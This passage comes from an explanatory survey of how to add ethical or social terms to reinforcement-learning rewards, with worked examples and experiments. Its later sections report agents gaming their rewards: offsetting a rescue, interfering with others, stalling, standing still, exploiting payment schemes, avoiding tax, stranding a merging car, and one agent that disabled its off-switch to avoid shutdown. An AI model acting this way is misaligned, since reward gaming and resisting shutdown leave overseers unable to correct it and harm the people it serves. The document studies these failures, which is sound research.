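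The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds, because a policy counts as "ethical" here only if it has the maximum score. Applied to the three policies above, the method returns a weight just over 1, so the robot follows C and never does its job. The method suits a duty that the robot can fulfil completely before getting on with its work, but it works poorly for one that the robot could always fulfil a little more.

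The theorem also does not protect against a badly chosen bonus. In the hospital corridor, the policy with the highest courtesy bonus was to keep lunging at a patient and backing away forever. That is the ethical policy under the definition above, so the theorem guarantees that some weight will make the robot follow it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explicitly take the ethical rewards as given and address only how to combine them with the task reward.

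Duties can also conflict. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a robot carrying a package over a narrow bridge, where it may push people into the river or find people already drowning. If the robot can reach a drowning person in time only by pushing someone else off the bridge, no policy has both the best penalty score and the best bonus score. In that case no ethical policy exists, so the theorem doesn't apply.

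### A limit on average violations

A designer may find it easier to name an acceptable number of violations than an exchange rate. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, write this as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, $R_{\text{task}}$ is the total task reward in an episode, $C$ is the number of violations in it and $d$ is the limit. During training, the agent receives the task reward minus $\lambda$ for each violation. After each update of the policy, the training program adjusts $\lambda$:

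$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the average number of violations in recent episodes and $\eta$ is a small step size. The program keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum. If the limit is 0.5, the recent average is 0.9 and $\eta$ is 0.1, then $\lambda$ rises by 0.04. Once the average drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. Because the program adjusts this weight, $\lambda$ can grow to match if the task reward doubles.

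The limit applies to the average, though, so the agent can meet it with a mixture of good and bad episodes. Suppose the designer of the robot with three policies requires an average social score of at least 3. The robot gets the most task reward by playing A 70 percent of the time and C 30 percent of the time. It averages exactly 3 on the social score and 7 on the task, compared with 4 on the task if it always plays B. But in the 70 percent of episodes when it plays A, it gives people no consideration.

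The adaptive multiplier pushes training towards this mixture. While it is below 1, the robot prefers A and the average social score is too low, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 1, the robot prefers C, the score is higher than required, and the multiplier falls. B is not the best choice at any value the multiplier takes.

### A strict priority order

Some conduct arguably shouldn't have a price at all. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to buy something and should never decide to steal it. A designer can express this with a *lexicographic* order, which ranks policies as a dictionary ranks words. With social score $S$ and task score $T$, policy $\pi$ ranks above policy $\pi'$ if

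$$S > S', \quad \text{or} \quad S = S' \ \text{and}\ T > T'$$

Ranking the social term strictly above the task reward requires no weight or common unit. But any social gain, however small, then takes priority over any loss on the task, so the robot plays C. Neufeld's Pac-Man agent followed this kind of ordering and stayed in its starting position because it could break no rules there.

A threshold makes the order less extreme. If the designer counts social scores only up to 3, then B and C tie at 3, A loses with 0, and B wins the tie on its task score. This works only if the robot has to choose one of the three policies and stick to it. If it can mix them and the order applies to average scores, a mixture of 70 percent A and 30 percent C also reaches 3 and beats B on the task.

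When an agent has several duties, somebody also has to rank them. Dargasz builds an agent that learns its ranking from corrections. If it leaves someone to drown, a moral judge (a program in the experiments) tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent then adds a rule linking a person in the water to a duty to rescue. It can also learn which duty comes first when a rescue would mean pushing someone off the bridge. The quality of the ranking therefore depends on the judge. Dargasz reports promising first results, along with limitations of the design.

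### A budget for each episode

The mixture of A and C slips through because the designer averages the scores first and judges them afterwards. Judging each episode first, and averaging the verdicts, closes the gap. If $G$ is the pair of scores from one episode and $u$ is a function that rates such pairs, the two approaches are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

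They are identical for a weighted sum but can differ a great deal for a rule with a threshold. Suppose $u$ gives credit for the task score only if the episode's social score is at least 3. Then A and C are worth 0, B is worth 4, and no mixture does better than B.

| Rule | What the robot plays | Average task score | Average social score | Episodes with a social score below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
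| Weight below 1 | A | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Weight above 1, or strict priority for people | C | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| At least 3 on average | A 70%, C 30% | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| At least 3 in every episode | B | 4 | 4 | 0% |

The protection lowers the task score by 3 points per episode compared with the average floor. It could also be made too strict. Ivanov and colleagues consider a designer who wants to maximise the reward of the worst-off agent in a group. Applying this objective at every step can hurt performance, because the agents must then share fairly at each moment, even though sharing fairly over the whole episode would have been enough.

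Singh and colleagues turn the idea into a reward that an agent can learn from. For an episode with task reward $R$ and $v$ violations, and a budget of $k$ violations, their rating is

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. With a budget of one, the switch is at almost exactly 1 for an episode with no violations, 0.998 for one violation and 0.002 for two. The agent therefore keeps nearly all its task reward until the second violation and then loses nearly all of it. Each violation also costs 1 point.

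This rating is only final when the episode ends, but learning is easier with feedback at every step. Singh and colleagues therefore pay out the change in the rating as it happens. At each step, the training program computes $u$ from the totals so far and pays the agent the difference from the step before. In the invented episode below, each kill is worth 2.5 points to the agent, close to its value in their experiment:

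| What happens | Task reward so far | Violations so far | Rating $u$ | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gathers resources | 20 | 0 | 20.00 | +20.00 |
| First kill | 22.5 | 1 | 21.44 | +1.44 |
| Second kill | 25 | 2 | −1.94 | −23.38 |
| The agent gathers more resources | 35 | 2 | −1.91 | +0.02 |

The first kill still increases the agent's total reward, so the agent has an incentive to use up its budget. A second kill cancels all the reward it has accumulated, and after that the task offers almost no reward.

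The rewards add up to the final rating because the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but here the final value remains and becomes the goal. The cancellation is exact only without discounting, and Singh and colleagues estimate that their usual discount factor of 0.99 introduces an error of up to 3 or 4 points of return. The agent also has to see its running totals, because the right action depends on whether it has already used its budget.

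### The Craftax experiment

Singh and colleagues compared the main methods in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They defined three dilemmas in which the unethical action was meant to earn more:

- In *No Killing*, cows, bats and snails are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- In *Sustainability*, each unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
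- In *Proportional Force*, killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation.

They trained agents in four ways: with a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, a range of fixed weights, a limit on average violations with an adaptive multiplier, and the per-episode rating. Under the fixed penalty, the episode ended at the first violation, at the fourth or not at all, depending on the version. The study, an August 2026 preprint, comprises 183 training runs of a billion game steps each, with three random seeds per setting. After training, they tested every agent in the same version of the game, without penalties, and counted every violation.

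Agents with no ethical term averaged a return of 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95 percent of *No Killing* episodes. All four methods could nearly eliminate the killing, but doing so lowered the return by 5 to 6 points. With the fixed penalty that never ended an episode, agents killed in 1 percent of episodes and averaged a return of 31.8. The per-episode rating with a budget of zero lowered both figures slightly further. A designer who wants no killing at all would therefore do about as well with the fixed penalty as with the rating.

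The methods differed once the designer was willing to tolerate an occasional kill. Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar average returns and counted episodes with more than one kill:

| Method in *No Killing* | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
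| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the per-episode limit lost no more return than the agent with the average limit. The robot with three policies lost 3 points for the same kind of protection, so the size of the loss evidently depends on the environment.

The gap between 0.4 and 1.3 percent is real but small, roughly 10 episodes against 31 in samples of about 2,400. The gap to the fixed weight is much larger, but the comparison is less even. Singh and colleagues consider it generous to the fixed weight, whose agent had the higher return. But that agent got some of its extra return by killing more. An agent trained with another weight had a return of 32.9 and averaged 1.18 kills in the worst tenth. The per-episode agent beat it on both measures, so the per-episode agent's advantage doesn't come only from the choice of weight.

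Singh and colleagues also checked whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could see its running totals. They gave the same information to an agent trained with a fixed weight. It reached a return of 32.5 with 1.12 kills in the worst tenth, much like other fixed-weight agents. They conclude that the rating made the difference. The evidence would be stronger if this agent had also reached a return near 34.

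Raising the budget from one kill to two and then four left the return roughly flat or slightly lower (34.2, 34.0 and 33.2), while kills in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10.

In *Sustainability*, at an average return of about 34.5, Singh and colleagues report that the per-episode agent went over a one-violation budget in 10 percent of episodes, against 55 percent for the agent with an average limit. Violations in the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 and 3.73, respectively. The per-episode agent's figures seem inconsistent, because if a tenth of its episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth would have to average at least 2. Both figures could be right if most of the bad episodes came from one seed and the averages are across seeds, or the 10 percent may count episodes with any violation. One seed did collapse in this dilemma, and the agents had little incentive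 to use their budget, because an extra unit of wood was worth only about as much as the charge for taking it. The direction of the result is still the same as in *No Killing*.

*Proportional Force* turned out not to test anything, since even agents with no ethical term almost never killed from a distance.

The paper's two tables also disagree on how often the per-episode agent killed anything in *No Killing*, giving 48 and 56 percent. The shares of episodes with more than one kill are more trustworthy because they fit the other figures. If 0.4 percent of all episodes have two kills, they make up 4 percent of the worst tenth, which then averages 1.04 kills, as reported. The experiment used a single game and only three seeds. It is good evidence that averages can hide how violations are distributed, but weaker evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

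### Whether one number can be enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising a *scalar* reward, a single number at each step, is sufficient to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They argue that this number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a method for the general problem will also solve special cases such as problems with several objectives.

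*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the claim in *Reward is enough* from an older one by Richard Sutton, a co-author of that paper, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The older claim matters more to a designer who wants to specify good conduct rather than explain how intelligence arises.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that agents need a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective. They point out that a weighted sum can't select policies like B, and that no scalar can represent a strict priority order. In response to the argument about generality, they say that vectors are more general, because a scalar is just a vector with one entry. They add that animals seem to work this way. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has produced creatures with many separate drives, such as pain, which needs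 an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours. They also argue that even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, using one would make unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely.

Their point about priority orders is consistent with the theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who compute a weight that reproduces such an order exactly, because the two results hold under different conditions. If scores can take any value, no weight on the social score reproduces the order, since some outcomes will always have social scores so close that the task score decides between them. With a finite number of policies, there is a smallest nonzero difference in social score, and a large enough weight makes that difference outweigh any difference in task score.

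The objection about B applies to weighted sums, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Singh and colleagues trained their per-episode agent on one number per step, and a rating of the same kind selects B, though this requires memory of earlier steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current situation and action, can express certain tasks in certain environments. For example, a task might allow the agent only one kill. If the agent's view of the game doesn't include its past kills, a Markov reward has to treat the second kill like the first. Once the number of kills is part of the situation, a scalar reward can score the two kills differently.

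A scalar can therefore be enough to train the agent, provided that the designer keeps the separate scores needed to compute it. Keeping them also addresses Ghasemi and Crowley's complaint that a single number hides trade-offs. Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on what a scalar can express. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when the designer changes the priorities, whereas an agent that has seen only the combined total has to learn again. They acknowledge, however, that vector rewards complicate learning in groups of agents, because games in which players have several scores may have no Nash equilibrium.

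### Learning the weights from people's choices

A designer who can't name a weight can ask people to compare examples of behaviour. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) first use demonstrations from several experts to learn one reward function per expert, which gives high scores to behaviour that resembles what that expert did. They then use people's comparisons to look for weights for combining these functions, along with any task reward the designer has written by hand.

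The program starts by treating all weights within a set range as equally likely and trains the agent on their average. From time to time, it shows a person two of the agent's recent runs and asks which is better. If the runs have score vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$, it assumes that a person with weights $w$ prefers the first with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot r_1}}{e^{\,w \cdot r_1} + e^{\,w \cdot r_2}}$$

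Suppose the first run scores 3 on the task and 1 on helping, and the second scores 1 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.8 on the task and 0.2 on helping values the runs at 2.6 and 1.2, and would choose the first with probability 0.80. Someone with the weights reversed would choose it with probability 0.40. If the person picks the first run, the program doubles the odds of the first set of weights relative to the second. It then trains on the new average weights and selects another pair of runs whose comparison should rule out as many weights as possible.

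In one test of MORAL, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people from a burning room and could also earn reward by standing at a fire extinguisher. A simulated person compared pairs of runs, always preferring the one with more people saved and using time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learns a single reward model from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher, even with 1,000 comparisons. MORAL had an advantage because it also received 50 demonstrations and the reward for fighting the fire. Still, a weighted sum was enough to closely reproduce the simulated person's strict priority order.

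A second test had packages to deliver, people to help, tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One expert demonstrated helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. Across a range of requested priorities, the agent usually matched the ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning that the simulated person wanted. But the more weight it put on deliveries, the more vases it broke, because the handwritten delivery reward had no penalty for breaking them.

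Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt an agent that used only the two experts' reward functions. They simulated a person who always preferred the run with more broken vases, but the agent broke fewer vases as training went on. Both experts had avoided the vases, so no positively weighted combination of their rewards could favour breaking them. The researchers note that this protection holds only if each of the combined rewards is safe.

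Programs gave all the answers, and real people are less consistent. When Peschl and colleagues replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the requested priorities.

MORAL also has the limits of a weighted sum. Suppose a person compares the three policies from the start of this section and always chooses B over A and B over C. No weights predict both choices. Under the formula above, the best fit is a weight of zero on both scores, which would mean that the person answers at random and cares about neither score, when in fact they care about both.

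People can also compare only the behavior that the agent shows them. Singh and colleagues had a version of this problem when they fitted a rating to pairs of episodes they had labelled with their own rule. In *Proportional Force*, no episode in the collection had more than one violation. The fitted rating correctly ranked clean episodes above those with a violation, but when the task reward was high, it ranked episodes with three violations above those with one.

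## How agents in simulated worlds game social terms

Whether an agent has gamed its reward depends on what the designer wanted, and people can disagree about that. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether an agent could raise one reward while lowering another, a narrower question that has a definite answer.

### When a proxy is hackable

Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under a reward that captures everything the designer wants, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the reward the agent trains on. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

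$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress during training but makes the outcome worse. For a shaped reward, the proxy is the sum of the task reward and the weighted social term.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the robot may neglect the kitchen. But any change that increases its reward leaves at least as many rooms clean, so this proxy is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot gains by switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone, which leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

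The first proxy is safe only because the robot must either always or never clean a given room. If the robot can also choose at random, it can game the proxy. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic with probability 0.9, and otherwise cleaning nothing, earns 0.9 and is worth 0.9. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the robot's reward by 0.9 while leaving the owner 0.1 worse off.

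Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. To calculate a policy's return, we multiply the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy takes that action there, then add the results. Return is therefore a linear function of these frequencies, like height on a tilted plane. Two rewards give two planes, and unless both slope the same way or one is flat, some small change to a policy that sometimes takes every action will raise one return and lower the other.

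Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't just copy the true ranking. But the designer's proxy may still be hackable, as the reward for the attic alone is, for example, even though the robot has only eight combinations of rooms to choose from.

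Potential-based shaping is safe in this sense for the task reward, but it can't add a new objective. A term that does add one must rank all policies exactly as the designer would, or agents can exploit the difference.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. Their definition counts even policies that no learning algorithm would ever find. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if the robot could instead solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though that possibility gives little reason to distrust the reward. They stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

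*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking closer to everyday use, based on a reference policy such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when the agent follows the reference policy, and optimising it counts as hacking if the resulting policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses this definition in its proofs, calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. An agent isn't hacking under this definition if it only misses a chance to do better; it has to leave people worse off than before.

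The theorem shows that gaming is nearly always possible. Finding out which kinds occur takes experiments.

### Payments for cooperation

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents can reward one another to encourage cooperation. Each agent learns whom to reward and for what, whereas Willis and colleagues' contract fixed the share of reward that each agent hands over. Besides its policy, each agent has an *incentive function*, which uses what the agent sees and what the others have just done to set a reward for each of them, between zero and a cap. Recipients train on their task reward plus the rewards they receive from other agents.

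Ordinary trial and error is bad at learning to pay. The payer bears the cost immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after learning from the payment, usually over many episodes. Yang and colleagues therefore train in pairs of episodes:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, counting the payments as reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with the new policies.
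4. Each payer works out how slightly different payments in the first episode would have altered the recipients' updates, and through them its own task reward in the second. It adjusts its incentive function accordingly.

In the last step, the payer maximises

$$\text{task return in the second episode} - \alpha \times \text{payments made in the first}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much it minds the expense.

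One test was the two-agent version of *Escape Room*, in which one agent has to go to a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. An agent that goes to the door while nobody is at the lever also loses 1 point. The best possible total is 9. Ordinary learners ended up with negative totals, while agents that could reward each other came close to 9. In *Cleanup*, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than inequity-averse agents did.

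Yang and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. One of their results suggests this risk. When they paired an ordinary learner with an agent that could reward others in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The pair's total was close to −3, compared with −2 for two agents that could reward each other, which both cooperated.

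Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, went looking for exploitation with the same method. The thesis measures it as

$$\max(0,\ G_{\text{independent}} - G_{\text{paid}})$$

where $G_{\text{paid}}$ is what an agent earns, including payments, when agents can pay one another, and $G_{\text{independent}}$ is what it earns among ordinary learners who can't. Chelărescu lowered the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. Ordinary learners then stay where they are and earn 0, which gives a clear point of comparison.

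In this version, agents were paid for going to the lever. One agent learned to go there and the other learned to leave by the door. Chelărescu observed that, during training, the agent at the door then stopped paying, but its partner kept going to the lever at a loss. This is almost the reverse of the more expected failure, in which a worker takes the money and does no work.

This happens because every payment lowers the payer's objective. Once the recipient goes to the lever out of habit, the payer gains by cutting the payment. By then the recipient has probably stopped trying alternatives, and it is slow to learn that staying put would be better. The game also leaves little room for a fair deal. The pair earns only 0.1 in total, so the payment has to be between 1 and 1.1 for neither agent to lose.

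Chelărescu then let agents refuse payments but still charged the sender for the refused ones. This prevented the exploitation but also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying put.

In Cleanup, the apple collector transferred so much reward to the cleaner that it finished with about −60, while the cleaner finished with about 100. Ordinary learners earned about 5 each. When the collector tried to give less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. The pair's total of 40 was still four times what two ordinary learners earned. Transfers cancel out in the total, so a designer who tracked only that number would have considered the result a success.

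Some evidence suggests that an agent could also collect rewards from another agent without doing the work. At intervals during training, Yang and colleagues tested an apple collector with three scripted partners: one that hit waste with its cleaning beam, one that fired the beam and missed, and one that moved around in the river without cleaning. Until about episode 35,000, the collector gave much more reward for hits. After episode 40,000 it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference. A learning partner might have exploited this, but a scripted one could not, so this form of gaming remains hypothetical.

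### Undoing a rescue to avoid a penalty

Side-effect penalties compare the state of the world with a baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained agents on small grids and found that two obvious baselines give an agent an incentive to behave badly.

The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the state in which the agent started. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent must walk to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt. Without the penalty, the agent leaves the sushi alone. When the penalty is added, the agent pushes the sushi off, because it would lose reward if the customer ate a dish that nobody can restore. The penalty is meant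 to limit the agent's own effects, but here it leads the agent to prevent a change made by someone else, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

In this grid, the agent loses no time by interfering. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a stricter version in which the agent must take a longer path to reach the sushi, so it interferes only if the penalty makes the detour worthwhile.

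The second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. In another task, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counts as a side effect. The trained agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

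Suppose, for illustration, that rescuing the vase earns a reward of 1, and the agent loses 0.05 for each step the vase stays intact after it would have broken, for up to 15 steps. An agent that keeps the vase safe throughout ends up with $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. An agent that puts it back immediately, so that it breaks two steps late, ends up with $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$.

Helping often means preventing something that would otherwise have happened, so penalizing an agent for changing what would have happened can give it a reason to undo its help. Suppose a hospital robot earns a reward for getting a fallen patient back on her feet, but its penalty is measured against a world in which she is still on the floor. Once it has collected the reward, it can reduce the penalty by laying her down again. This example is inferred from how the penalty works, as nobody has trained such a robot.

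A third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt and collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But on its own, this baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, by then the vase is already on the belt in both worlds being compared. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen after each action if the agent then did nothing.

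*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports the delay problem in a trained agent. In one of the paper's grids, the agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is running, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch keeps the agent running for good, which is worth $1/(1 - 0.996) = 250$, so a penalty that compared this with being switched off would be 250. The penalty instead compares it with waiting one step, after which the agent can still disable the switch, an option worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1. The trained agent disabled the switch, although its penalty was designed partly to keep agents easy to correct.

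The way change is measured can also leave some damage unpenalized. One early measure considers only how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. The penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break another ninety-nine with no further penalty. In a grid where the agent has to push a box out of its way, agents trained with this measure failed under every baseline, because the penalty for pushing the box permanently into a corner was no larger than the penalty for pushing it somewhere harmless.

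All these results come from tiny grids that researchers built to expose particular faults. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) calls the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but concludes that important challenges remain.

### Standing still, stalling and quitting

Neufeld's Pac-Man avoided every penalty by staying where it was. Turner and colleagues found similar behavior with a side-effect penalty weighted by $\lambda$. In their grids, the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode and removes all of its ability to pursue auxiliary goals. They scale the penalty so that this total loss subtracts exactly $\lambda$, leaving a net reward of $1 - \lambda$ for finishing. At their usual weight of 0.67, the net reward is 0.33 and the agent finishes, but it never finished at any weight above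 1.

The same problem comes up in driving, where the car's designer wants to protect other road users as well as the passengers. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), collision penalties are among the most common reward terms, but a car can avoid most collisions by standing still. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this "an excellent method for avoiding collisions". As a precaution, rather than in response to observed gaming, it gives its simulated car a minimum speed.

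A milder version did occur in training. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first rewarded a car for every second that it kept any positive speed. The car learned to avoid collisions but became "too conservative", since crawling earned as much reward as driving at a normal pace. The researchers then switched to a reward for high speed. The paper mentions the problem only in passing and doesn't report how slowly the car went.

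The review also describes rewards that include a small bonus for each step without a collision. With such a bonus, a car can earn more by staying parked than by driving to its destination, even if it is also rewarded for arriving. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, arriving earns 5, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. A car that arrives after 30 steps earns $3 + 5 = 8$, while one that never leaves its parking space earns 10. The review does not report any car that behaved this way.

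Another case of stalling comes from the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which they call a "pacifist run". Some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they survived without moving or shooting. However, the researchers judged the agents by their ordinary game score, so pacifism was part of the reward but not the true objective.

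Agents also stall to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes an agent trained to find situations in which a mobile robot becomes dangerous. Its reward added up the risk over time, so it repeatedly created moderately risky situations instead of causing a collision. Cutting off long episodes reduced the stalling but didn't stop it. When the researchers instead rewarded only the riskiest moment, they saw no more stalling, and the agent found more collisions. This was an ordinary task reward, but an agent could also stall to exploit a social term that adds up over time, such as a reward for each minute spent close to a lonely patient.

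Ending the episode is another way to avoid penalties. A hypothetical hospital robot that expects to earn 3 for its deliveries and lose 5 for getting in people's way would do better by driving into a stairwell and ending its shift at 0. The closest observed case does not involve social conduct. Turner and colleagues cite an agent that deliberately died in a video game before reaching a level where points were initially harder to score.

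### Tax avoidance in a simulated economy

In the cases so far, the designer fixed the social term before training. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) instead trained an agent, the *planner*, to set it. The planner taxes the other agents' incomes and divides the revenue equally among them. Its reward is the change in social welfare, measured either as equality times productivity or as the agents' average well-being, with more weight given to those with low incomes. The other agents collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses to maximise their own well-being, which rises with after-tax income and falls with work. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each.

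Trained agents with high incomes learned to shift work from one tax year to another so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets. The researchers compared the tax these agents paid with what they would have owed on the same income spread evenly across years.

Agents can lower their tax by bunching income into one year because of how the planner sets its rates. In the version with four agents, the planner charged the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and just above. Suppose instead, to simplify, that the rates were 10 percent up to 40 coins, 50 percent from 40 to 160, and 10 percent on anything more. An agent that earns 120 coins in each of two years pays 44 a year, or 88 in total. If it earns all 240 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays $4 + 60 + 8 = 72$, which is 16 less.

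When tax rates only rise with income, bunching income increases the total tax. At rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent on the same three brackets, the steady earner pays 56 over the two years and the agent that alternates pays 80. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues saw no such avoidance under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, which has rising rates.

The planner trained against agents that avoided tax, and its schedule still came out ahead without using rising rates. It beat the *Saez tax*, a standard formula from economic theory, by 8 percent on the weighted average and by 12 percent on equality times productivity, and it beat the US-style schedule on both measures. A designer who judged schedules only by whether agents could game them would have chosen a worse one. These results hold for a toy economy, and Zheng and colleagues caution against applying them to a real one.

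*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the project, reported that agents vary their incomes across tax periods, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites the work for this behaviour.

### A high average at somebody's expense

Sums and averages can be high even when some agents get nothing, as with the lazy agents in Cleanup. Pan and colleagues found a starker case on a simulated highway, where most cars imitated human drivers and the trained agent controlled cars that had to merge from a ramp. The designer wanted short commutes with little hard acceleration, but the reward used average speed in place of commute time. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged, which let highway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed but left the passengers on the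 ramp stranded.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average speed is $600/21 \approx 28.6$. Over one kilometre, everyone's trip takes 40 seconds if the car merges. If it stops and waits ten minutes, the others take about 33 seconds, but the average trip rises to about 60. Both measures are averages over the same people, but a stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, while its passengers' travel time keeps growing as they wait.

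Pan and colleagues deliberately misspecified nine rewards, including the one in the traffic case, across four environments. They varied the size of the agents' networks and checked whether the true return fell as the return under the misspecified reward rose.

| Environment | What was wrong with the reward | True return fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
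| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic control | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic control | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
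| Insulin dosing | Medical risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the five cases where the true return fell, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*, and in the cases they examined closely, the agent's behaviour changed at the same point. The behaviour of smaller agents gave little warning of the drops. A designer who tested the traffic reward on a small agent would have seen considerate merging and might have expected a larger agent to merge more smoothly.

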